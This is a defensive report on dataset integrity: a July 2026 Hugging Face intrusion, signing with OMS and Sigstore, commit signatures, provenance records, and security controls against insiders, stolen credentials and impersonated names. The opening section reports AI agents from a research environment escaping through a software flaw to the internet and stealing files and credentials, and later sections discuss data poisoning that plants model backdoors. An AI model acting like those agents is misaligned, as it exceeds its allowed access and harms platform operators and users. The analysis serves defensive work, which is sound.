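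Independent researchers could examine some of the evidence because the agents had stored stolen files and tools in public repositories, which a more careful attacker would probably have avoided. The team writing in SC Media listed 544 files in two of these repositories and retrieved 510. The agents had uploaded the files over about eight and a half hours, in a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. The files document part of the break-in in detail, but researchers can't use them to confirm that the Hub's other datasets were unchanged.

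### Repairs and later changes

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let an uploaded dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened its rules on which programs can run in its clusters. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Replacing credentials was especially urgent because the agents had left some of them in public. The files that the SC Media team retrieved included a database credential with no expiry date, which the team reported to the affected party. Anyone who had already copied that credential could have kept using it until somebody replaced it, even after the original weakness was closed.

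Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, using a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones. But the company still changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. About two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, according to noze's daily figures, so slow weekend responses may have been part of the problem.

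OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and shut down the research model. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. JFrog released a fix for the flaw in its software that the agents had exploited to reach the internet.

These measures make another intrusion less likely, but they don't help users tell whether a particular dataset changed in July. If Hugging Face had a backup from before 9 July, it could publish each public dataset's commit hash from that time. Users could then see which datasets had changed since and ask the publishers about any suspicious commits.

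Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced a check of this kind, or any other new remedy for the intrusion, since October 2026. On 25 November, its original disclosure still stated that the company was assessing whether customer data was affected. It didn't mention that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which the technical timeline had identified four months earlier.

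## How hashes, signatures and provenance records protect a dataset

After the July 2026 intrusion, users needed an old copy, a saved hash or the platform's assurance to tell whether a public dataset had changed. A digital signature would have given them another way to check. It proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a particular set of files, and users can verify it on their own machines without trusting the server that delivered the data.

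The best-documented system for signing machine-learning files combines OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) with Sigstore. OMS is a signature format that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, introduced in June 2025. Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign files with an ordinary online account, so they don't have to guard a secret key for years. The developers of OMS designed it for models, but the steps are the same for a dataset.

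### From a list of hashes to a checked signature

Suppose the university lab from the film-review example wants to sign its dataset, a folder containing the compressed reviews, a description and a licence. The signing program computes a hash of each file, lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, and signs the manifest as a whole. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues against signing each file separately, because users would have to fetch and check many signatures and the files could become inconsistent with one another.

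The manifest alone would give little protection, because someone who can change the reviews can usually also replace a list of hashes stored beside them. The lab therefore signs the manifest using a pair of mathematically linked keys. It computes the signature from the manifest with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the manifest can't produce a new signature that passes this check without the private key.

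A lab that keeps the same private key for years may eventually leak it, as many publishers have leaked their write tokens. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signing program saves the signature in a separate file and does not change the data files.

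Sigstore also records each signing event in a transparency log, a public, append-only list. The log lets users check a signature long after the certificate has expired. Signers can also use it to detect misuse. If the log shows that the lab's account signed something on a night when nobody was working, someone else may have gained access to the account. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing program, advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

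Before using the data, the user runs the same program in checking mode. It checks the signature and the log entry, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that the signer is the one the user expected. The user has to supply the expected signer's name and login provider, because the program can't determine whom the user means to trust.

The reliability of a signature check therefore depends heavily on where the user found the signer's account name. If users copy it from the dataset's page, anyone who can edit that page can substitute another. IBM, which signs its Granite models, gives the expected account in its own documentation, and a lab could print its account in the paper that introduces the dataset.

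### Support for datasets in 2026

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets among the files that a single OMS signature can cover. The same developers are more cautious elsewhere. Sigstore's announcement of the signing program treats datasets as a future extension, and CoSAI says the approach can apply to them "once the software components are in place". In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposed recording models and datasets in one manifest.

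The program hashes any files in a folder, whatever their contents, so the lab could probably sign its reviews today. The gap is probably in the surrounding tools, and users would benefit more if download functions and repository pages checked the signature automatically.

The clearest examples of signing in use all concern models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype for automatic signing. IBM still calls its model signing experimental and warns that later versions may break it.

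A publisher can also upload a signature to a repository that has no special support for signatures, since a signature is a file like any other. Users then have to download the folder and run the checking program themselves, as in IBM's instructions.

The signer isn't always the creator. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, not that Meta approved it. Likewise, if a company signed its own cleaned-up copy of the film reviews, the signature wouldn't show whether the lab agreed with the cleaning.

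### One signed dataset and five events

In March, the lab signs its reviews with a Google account that it uses only for signing. A third company, Team C, finds the account's name in the lab's paper and sets its software to reject any download that the account hasn't signed. Five things might then go wrong:

| Event | What Team C's check reports | What else could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
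| A thief with a write token changes 250 labels | Failure: the hashes don't match | Nothing more needed |
| A thief who also controls the signing account changes and signs them | Success | An unexpected entry in the log |
| The lab's maintainer changes and signs them | Success | A comparison with the March revision |
| A stranger signs an altered copy under a look-alike name | Failure: wrong signer | Nothing more needed |
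| A stranger re-registers the lab's old Hub name and signs an altered copy | Failure: wrong signer | Nothing more needed |

The thief in the first row has other options, but most of them also fail. If he deleted the signature, Team C's software would reject the unsigned download. If he signed the altered files with his own account, the signature would not match the account Team C expects. He could, however, restore an older revision with its valid signature, perhaps to bring back errors that the lab had since corrected. The check would then succeed, because a signature shows that the lab approved a revision at some point, not that it is the latest. Team C could guard against this by recording the newest revision it has accepted.

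In the second case, the thief has to steal both a token to upload the files and an account to sign them. Short-lived certificates help if he steals only a certificate, which soon expires, but if he can log in as the lab, Sigstore will issue him a new one. The log would then contain an entry that the lab didn't expect. Somebody has to check the log to notice it, though, and Team C might train on the altered reviews before the lab warns anyone. If the lab used an ordinary key without a log, it might never find out that the thief had signed the files.

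The maintainer's revision passes because the signature is meant to prove his approval. Jia Tan's XZ packages also had valid signatures. Sigstore's announcement suggests that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. That could work against an employee who signs outside the normal process, if the company notices the entry, but not against someone whose job is to sign, because his harmful revision produces the same kind of entry as his honest ones.

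Signing earlier would narrow the insider's opportunity. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. The lab could sign the labels when its annotators finish and again when it publishes them. If only the maintainer's final edits come between the two signatures, the lab can review every difference. This wouldn't catch someone who changed the labels before the first signature.

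The look-alike fails verification only because Team C already knows which signer to expect. If a user copied the signer's name from the fake page, verification would succeed. The people behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed their files as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. OpenSSF's claim that signing on Kaggle means "no more guessing whether a model came from 'Meta' or a spoofed account" is true only for users who read the signer's name and know the real one.

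Team C is safe from the re-registered name because the lab signs with a Google account, which the stranger didn't get when he registered the old name on Hugging Face. This protection could fail if the signing identity were itself a name that somebody could re-register. For automatic signing from GitHub, Sigstore's expected identity is the address of a script in a repository. Someone who took over an abandoned GitHub name and recreated the script at the same address might match that identity, unless the checking program also looked at a permanent account number. An email address has the same weakness if the lab lets its domain expire.

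### The author's name on a commit

Git, which keeps the history of repositories on GitHub and the Hub, has an older kind of signature for commits. Each commit includes an author's name and email address, but the author's computer fills these in as plain text. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can upload changes to a repository but doesn't check who wrote them. As an example, readers can make a commit as Elon Musk, and GitHub will link it to his profile.

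An author signs a commit with a private key on their own computer and uploads the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. The Hub then marks the commit "Verified". It marks a commit "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature, and leaves unsigned commits unmarked. A thief with only a write token couldn't produce a verified commit in the maintainer's name, but one who could log in to the maintainer's account probably could, by adding his own key in the settings.

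Users may also be unable to check the Hub's badge for themselves. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reports that checking signatures on his own computer gave different results from the website because he didn't have some people's public keys. Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had not set a date, according to the reply. Without them, users can't rely on commit signatures to check data independently when the platform itself may be compromised. An OMS signature avoids this problem because the material needed to check it can be kept with the files, even when they are moved to another website.

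Jiang and colleagues found that in August 2022, only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face (0.21%) had signed commits, and only two verified organisations had a repository with signed commits. These figures are dated and don't cover datasets.

Newer studies of ordinary software found more signatures, but GitHub made many of them itself, because it automatically signs changes that people make on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33.27% of 869,437 commits, but on only 9.65% of the 399,520 that were not made on the website or by bots.

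In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found that 17.59% were signed. About half of all authors had at least one commit signed by a platform but no key of their own, and only 0.74% had a personal key. An unsigned commit is therefore no reason to suspect a dataset, because most commits are unsigned.

Even a personal key may not identify one person. Mockus checked 32,192 keys that had each been used to sign under two names, which an existing catalogue treated as different people. For 72% of the keys, he found nothing to suggest that the names belonged to the same person, and concluded that two people were sharing the key. If the lab's members shared a key, a signature would show that somebody in the lab had approved the 250 changes, but not who.

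### How many developers pin

A team that pins, like Team B, gets one fixed set of files whether or not the lab signs them. A signature is more useful to a team that wants the lab's updates, because the team can accept new files without knowing their hashes in advance.

Few developers seem to pin the models they use to a fixed version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 GitHub applications that had at least 100 stars and used ready-made models, as they stood in February 2024. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version. The study counted movable version labels as well as commit hashes, so the share pinned to a fixed version may have been smaller. All 47 gave the version only in their code, where a new team member might not think to look for it.

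Those figures are for models, but developers load datasets with similar code. Software researchers increasingly treat leaving versions unpinned as a fault. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists unpinned model versions as one of nine poor practices in programs that use language models.

### Records of where the data came from

Team C can use a signature to check that the lab approved a table of reviews, but needs a provenance record to learn where the reviews came from and who labeled them. CoSAI distinguishes a claim that files are the right ones from a claim that someone made them from particular inputs by a particular process. SLSA, a project to secure software production, calls a signed statement of this kind an "attestation" in *Software attestations*. An attestation can contain much more than a plain signature on a file.

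Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. A Croissant file can list the creators, the licence, the columns and a hash for each data file. On its own, the file is ordinary text, and someone who can edit the dataset can usually edit the description too. If a platform rewrites the file automatically after every upload, the new hashes will match the altered labels. The lab could prevent this by including the Croissant file in its signed manifest. Team C would then know that the description came from the lab, but the description could still be inaccurate.

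C2PA, a standard best known for recording the history of photographs, also links a file to the earlier files that went into it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this to training data, using the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits that people download in compressed form. The signed record for the uncompressed file can list the compressed one as an "ingredient", so a user can confirm that nothing changed in between.

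The film-review lab could keep such records for each stage of its work, from the raw reviews to the annotators' labels to the published table. If somebody later questioned the 250 positive reviews, an investigator with the earlier files could see that the annotators had marked them negative and that the labels changed in the last step, which the maintainer signed.

The maintainer could still lie by recording the 250 changes as corrections made after a second reading, and the record would carry a valid signature. The signature stops other people from altering his account, but it doesn't guarantee that the account is true. CoSAI accepts this limitation. Its approach lets users decide whose claims to believe and trust a person less if a claim turns out to be false. That is reasonable for future decisions but doesn't help a team that has already trained on the data.

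An insider would find it harder to lie if other people or systems made some of the records. Suppose the website where annotators work signs each day's labels before the maintainer receives them. He can still change the labels, but anyone who compares his version with the signed one will see which labels he changed and can ask for evidence of the second reading. To hide the changes, he would have to control the website as well. Small volunteer projects often can't arrange this because one person runs everything.

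Records also help after an attack. Maruseac describes a system in which a company could look up every model trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. Without such records, if the lab announced that 250 labels were wrong, the two companies might not know which of their classifiers had used them.

### Costs for publishers and users

Hashing a large dataset takes time. A program that hashes one gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes for a terabyte, but about three and a half days for 300 terabytes of images. Splitting the work among machines makes it faster, and OMS programs can hash large files in pieces. Users who stream a dataset start training before they have received the whole file, so they would need a separate hash for each piece and a program that checks each piece as it arrives.

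Datasets also change more often than models. A lab that adds reviews to its dataset every night has to sign a new version every night, so it will probably use a script. Anyone who can edit that script can then publish signed data. Converting the files to another format also breaks the signature, even if every review stays the same. If users see too many of these false alarms, they may turn off signature checking.

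Some publishers may not like the public log because it permanently records the time of each signature and the identity of any volunteer who signs with a personal account. They can instead use the signing program with a private Sigstore server or an ordinary key, but then they have to run the server or protect the key.

CoSAI also expects problems between organisations. A company that wants full provenance records may have suppliers who provide only a basic signature, or none, and it must decide how to handle their files. If Team C rejected every unsigned dataset, it would have very little data to train on. Tools also differ in the formats they use for signatures and records.

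Publishers do most of this work, while the people who use the data get most of the benefit. This is probably why the Kaggle prototype signs models automatically. Authors upload a model as usual, and the platform signs it under the identity of the account that uploaded it. If Kaggle did the same for datasets, signing would take publishers almost no effort, and users could detect changes made in the platform's storage after the upload.

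But automatic signing removes the protection in the first row of Team C's table, because a thief who could upload to the lab's account would receive a valid signature for his altered reviews without stealing anything else. The lab can avoid this by signing the reviews itself before uploading them, using a separate account and a computer that doesn't hold the write token.

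## What general security procedures catch and what they miss

Few publishers seem to sign their datasets, so most rely on the security measures they use for everything else. Universities and companies scan files for malware, require two-factor login for staff and log user activity. These measures make it harder to break into an account or a server. They are much weaker against someone who has permission to change a dataset, and they do little about a stranger who publishes data under a name they registered themselves.

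### Scanners and login checks

A malware scanner looks for code or files that resemble known attacks. *Development-time threats*, part of the non-profit OWASP's guide to AI security, advises people who get a model from a less trusted source to check it for instructions that run commands or open files. Altered film-review labels contain no such instructions and can't harm the computer that opens the file, so a scanner that works correctly would pass all 250 of them in the lab's dataset.

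Scanning can still protect a dataset indirectly. OWASP also recommends virus scanning on engineers' machines, which might catch a program like the fake Privacy Filter before it steals a maintainer's session. The scan might also miss such a program, as Hugging Face's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 model.

Another kind of scanner searches for exposed credentials. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends continuous monitoring for passwords and tokens that developers have left in readable text. Such monitoring could find a write token in a notebook before its owner publishes the notebook.

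Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so it stops a thief who has only the password. It does not stop someone who uses the tokens that Lasso found, which needed no login, or someone who steals a browser session after the maintainer has signed in. Insiders can pass the check with their own credentials, and so can a stranger who has re-registered an abandoned name and now controls the account.

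### Permissions and logs

Least privilege limits how many datasets one person or token can change. OWASP recommends storing data in separate areas for different kinds of work. For example, application developers may need to read the training data but not change it, and a company can close its model-training area to the people who collect the data. But someone has to correct the labels, and least privilege doesn't remove that person's access because the job requires it.

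d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, list two other common defences against insiders. One is software that learns how each user normally behaves and looks for departures from the pattern. The other tries to prevent confidential data from leaving the organisation. Neither suits this problem very well. Changing labels is normal behaviour for a maintainer, and someone who poisons a dataset doesn't need to take anything out.

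d'Aliberti and colleagues write that organisations use few technical methods to stop a malicious insider from adding poisoned data to a curated dataset. Their paper is mainly about privacy, and they don't test any defence against such an insider. Most of the technologies they recommend keep data secret during processing, which is little help when the dataset is public.

Activity logs record which account made each change. OWASP suggests watching them for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. That rule would have flagged xAI's night-time prompt edit and the weekend activity in the July 2026 intrusion. It would be nearly useless for a volunteer project whose members work in the evenings and live in different time zones. An employee can also avoid it by making the harmful edit during office hours.

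Logs are more useful after an attack, when investigators know what to look for. Even then, anything an attacker does with a stolen token appears under the real maintainer's name.

### Vetting and review

OWASP's security measures include screening development staff. An employer can check a candidate's identity, references and criminal record. These checks might have exposed someone like Jia Tan, but XZ Utils, like most volunteer projects, had no employer to run them. Screening also usually happens before an employee has any reason to cause harm. For instance, the grievance that ByteDance attributed to its intern probably arose after the intern joined.

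Managers also have to remove access that people no longer need. The Beijing engineer had presumably passed any checks his employer made when hiring him, but his old password still worked.

Two-person review requires a second person to approve a change before users receive it. This can stop a dishonest maintainer or someone with one stolen access token, but only if the system enforces the rule and the reviewer can recognise the harm. Enforcement failed at xAI in May 2025, when somebody bypassed a review that the company required.

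The harder problem with datasets is recognising a harmful change. A reviewer can reasonably check 250 changed labels, but reading 10,000 new reviews would take about two weeks of full-time work. The reviewer will probably read a few dozen, confirm that the file loads and approve the rest.

Giving reviewers more time wouldn't always help them catch malicious edits. *AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, warns that some edits look valid to human reviewers but affect what a model learns. For example, an attacker could add a faint pattern to photographs and leave every label correct, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them.

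### Incident response

An organisation can revoke stolen credentials, restore an earlier revision and warn users only after somebody notices the attack. It can then act quickly, as happened after Lasso's warnings.

Restoring the dataset doesn't repair the models trained on it. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. They warn that rebuilding a model may take considerable time and money. If Team A discovered in September that the labels had changed in April, it would need the March data, a list of the models it had trained since the change and probably another training run. Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping training data in secure storage, which would give the team the March data and might help it find the cause.

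*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes a way to diagnose poisoning by matching a model's symptoms to known attacks and their defences. This might work for a classifier that suddenly performs badly, but it is less useful against a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

*AI Data Security* offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Sudden, large changes suggest an attack, and slow ones suggest drift. A team that relied on this rule could easily overlook an insider who added five poisoned reviews a night.

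### Seven measures against four routes

The table assumes the publisher and the platform apply each measure competently. "Limits" means the measure makes the attack harder, smaller or shorter. Each verdict is based on a documented incident or test ("case") or on how the measure works ("reasoning"). The cases involved models, prompts or unauthorised access, and none involved a poisoned public dataset, so applying them to datasets also takes some reasoning.

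| Measure | Insider | Stolen credentials | Re-registered name | Look-alike name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Misses: a false label is not code (reasoning) | Limits: may catch software that steals tokens (reasoning) | Misses: altered rows contain no code (reasoning) | Misses: Hugging Face's scanners passed even a fake Qwen2 with a harmful program (case) |
| Multi-factor login | Misses: the insider logs in as himself (reasoning) | Limits: stops a stolen password, but Lasso's tokens needed no login (case) | Misses: the stranger now owns the account (reasoning) | Misses: the impostor uses his own account (reasoning) |
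| Least privilege | Limits: the insider can reach fewer datasets (reasoning) | Limits: only 77 of Lasso's 1,681 tokens could write to an organisation's repositories (case) | Misses: the stranger has full rights over the name (reasoning) | Misses: the researcher who registered a company's name controlled everything in the account (case) |
| Activity logs | Limits: xAI could date the May edit, but only after users saw its effects (case) | Limits: Hugging Face reconstructed much of the July intrusion afterwards (case) | Misses: the real publisher's log shows no change (reasoning) | Misses: the real publisher's log shows no change (reasoning) |
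| Staff vetting | Limits: may exclude people with false identities or a bad record (reasoning) | Misses: the thief is not on the staff (reasoning) | Misses: the stranger is not on the staff (reasoning) | Misses: the impostor is not on the staff (reasoning) |
| Two-person review | Limits: xAI required review, but somebody got around it (case) | Limits: the thief needs another person's approval (reasoning) | Misses: the stranger approves his own changes (reasoning) | Misses: the impostor approves his own changes (reasoning) |
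| Incident response | Limits: xAI reversed the February edit once users pointed it out (case) | Limits: owners cancelled leaked tokens once Lasso told them (case) | Limits: Google now blocks models whose authors' accounts are gone (case) | Limits: Hugging Face removed Open-OSS after a report (case) |

No measure completely stops any of the four routes. Multi-factor login comes closest because it stops a thief who has only a password. Only 11 of the 28 verdicts are based on a case, and those on staff vetting are based entirely on reasoning.

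Six of the seven measures miss both kinds of false name. They protect the real publisher's account and systems, which the stranger doesn't touch. Protection against false names has to come mainly from the platform's naming rules and users who check where an address leads.

### What the guidance asks for

The US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the *AI Data Security* guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the guidance, organisations must protect data against insider threats as well as outside attackers from the moment they take it in.

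The agencies want the organisation to sign the dataset on arrival and keep it in a signed database that allows additions but, as far as possible, no deletions. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and the database stores it as a new entry. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it cancels the run and audits the whole database.

These steps would make it hard for one of Team A's own employees to alter its stored copy secretly. They wouldn't protect the team from the lab's maintainer, whose 250 altered labels would already be in the file when the team signed it. The agencies ask publishers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, but a malicious maintainer could falsely certify this. The guidance covers expired domains but not re-registered or look-alike account names. The agencies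 tell users to choose authoritative sources, which is hard to do if an impostor looks authoritative.

Booth and colleagues add AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software. They give high priority to protecting training data from unauthorised changes and to checking it for poisoning before use. They also recommend verifying the integrity and origin of datasets acquired from others. The advice on unauthorised changes doesn't cover the lab's maintainer, who was authorised to edit labels. They mention approval by several people only for a model's parameters, and they list human examination of the data as something to consider, a level below a recommendation. They don't discuss false publisher names, but they do ask developers to record which data has no known origin.

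OWASP is more explicit about insiders who poison data. It lists ways to change data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, and calls several of them "very much possible" for an insider. For some sensitive material, including the human feedback that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, it recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change.

It also tells customers to examine a supplier's reputation, access controls and claims about where data came from, and to consider contractual warranties. These checks cover the supplier's own insiders. A company that buys labeled images can ask who can change the labels, but someone who downloads a volunteer's dataset has no contract and may never get an answer. OWASP recommends digital signatures to confirm who supplied a file, but doesn't mention re-registered or look-alike names.

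Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people who draft AI standards. They describe risks and remedies without recommending when to use the remedies, and they mostly leave out measures that existing international standards cover, so the absence of staff vetting doesn't mean they think it unimportant. They warn that poisoned fine-tuning data can be hard to find by inspection, and that projects may collect such data from anonymous contributors. Their cybersecurity section covers insiders who might copy a company's models or code, but not those who might edit its datasets. It doesn't mention impersonated datasets either.

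NIST announced a draft update of its general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) in December 2025. According to NIST slides, the agency planned to finish it by 31 March 2026 and add practices for improving security processes and delivering reliable software updates, neither of which is specific to datasets. The July 2024 edition of the AI advice by Booth and colleagues is the latest on a NIST publication list.

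NIST has also drafted a separate cybersecurity profile for AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* says the profile offers considerations and references but no specific instructions. OWASP's page already refers to a 2026 edition of its list of risks for language models and now includes advice on AI agents.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

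Security specialists could reasonably argue that datasets need only the same care as software. OWASP gives this view some support. It says that companies can protect training data by adding it to their existing security system, and that the main international standard for such systems can cover AI development if companies list the data among the things to protect.

Many of the weaknesses in this field come from neglecting ordinary precautions. Developers published tokens in their code, organisations gave members more access than they needed, and teams downloaded whatever version was newest. Careful software teams keep their own copies of the libraries they use, pin the versions and ask a second person to approve anything new. A team that did this with datasets would not have received the maintainer's April edit automatically, and the second person might have questioned an unfamiliar namespace.

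Code can also be hard to judge. Reviewers missed the backdoor in XZ Utils, so the difficulty of reviewing datasets may differ from that of reviewing code only in degree.

The opposing argument is that the harm in a poisoned dataset comes from what the data means. A programmer can run code to see which files it opens and test whether it gives the right answer, but there is no such test for whether a lukewarm film review is positive. OWASP supports this view as well, warning that standard data quality checks are not enough because an attacker may have altered the data on purpose. A check that every label is either "positive" or "negative" would pass all 250 false labels.

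Booth and colleagues seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They added a practice for checking training data before use because NIST's general framework had none. They also point out that AI blurs the boundary between a system's code and its data.

Independent relabeling is one control that does examine meaning. The lab could give the 250 changed reviews to a second annotator who sees neither the old nor the new labels. If the annotator called most of them negative, the lab would have good reason to reject the change. This takes a couple of hours and needs no security expertise. It would miss a hidden trigger in a correctly labeled photograph and be much less decisive for reviews on which honest people disagree.

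Some other data-specific controls look weaker. *AI Data Security* and OWASP both suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean examples did little to weaken the backdoor in fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. OWASP also lists a method that measures each example's effect on a model's performance and rejects the harmful ones. A backdoor example could pass because it may leave ordinary performance unchanged.

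Splitting the data among several models may work better. OWASP suggests this to detect poisoning, since a poisoned model may give different answers from the rest. If a developer divided a collection with 250 poisoned documents at random among five models, each would receive about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker could then plant five times as many. The developer would also have to train five models, each on a fifth of the data.

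The experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues offers some evidence that specialised checks catch alterations that general caution misses. Adding the five-part audit to a general instruction to be critical more than doubled how often AI agents flagged the altered data. But the altered copies came from unknown accounts, so a simple rule to use only approved publishers would have excluded them without anyone examining the data.

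Ordinary security measures may be enough against many outsiders if users apply them to download addresses as well as to their own accounts, but they are not enough against a patient insider. The best evidence is the XZ Utils backdoor, where an insider defeated both review and signatures. Because XZ Utils is ordinary software, the case also counts against the idea that data is a special case.

Researchers could test the two views more directly with an experiment that nobody appears to have run. They would send reviewers at several organisations a pull request with 250 false labels among 2,000 honest corrections. Half the reviewers would follow their usual procedure for code, and the other half would also have a sample of the changed rows relabeled independently. If both groups rejected the request about equally often, stricter use of existing procedures would probably be enough for this kind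 of attack. If only the second group rejected it, publishers would have a strong reason to pay for relabeling.
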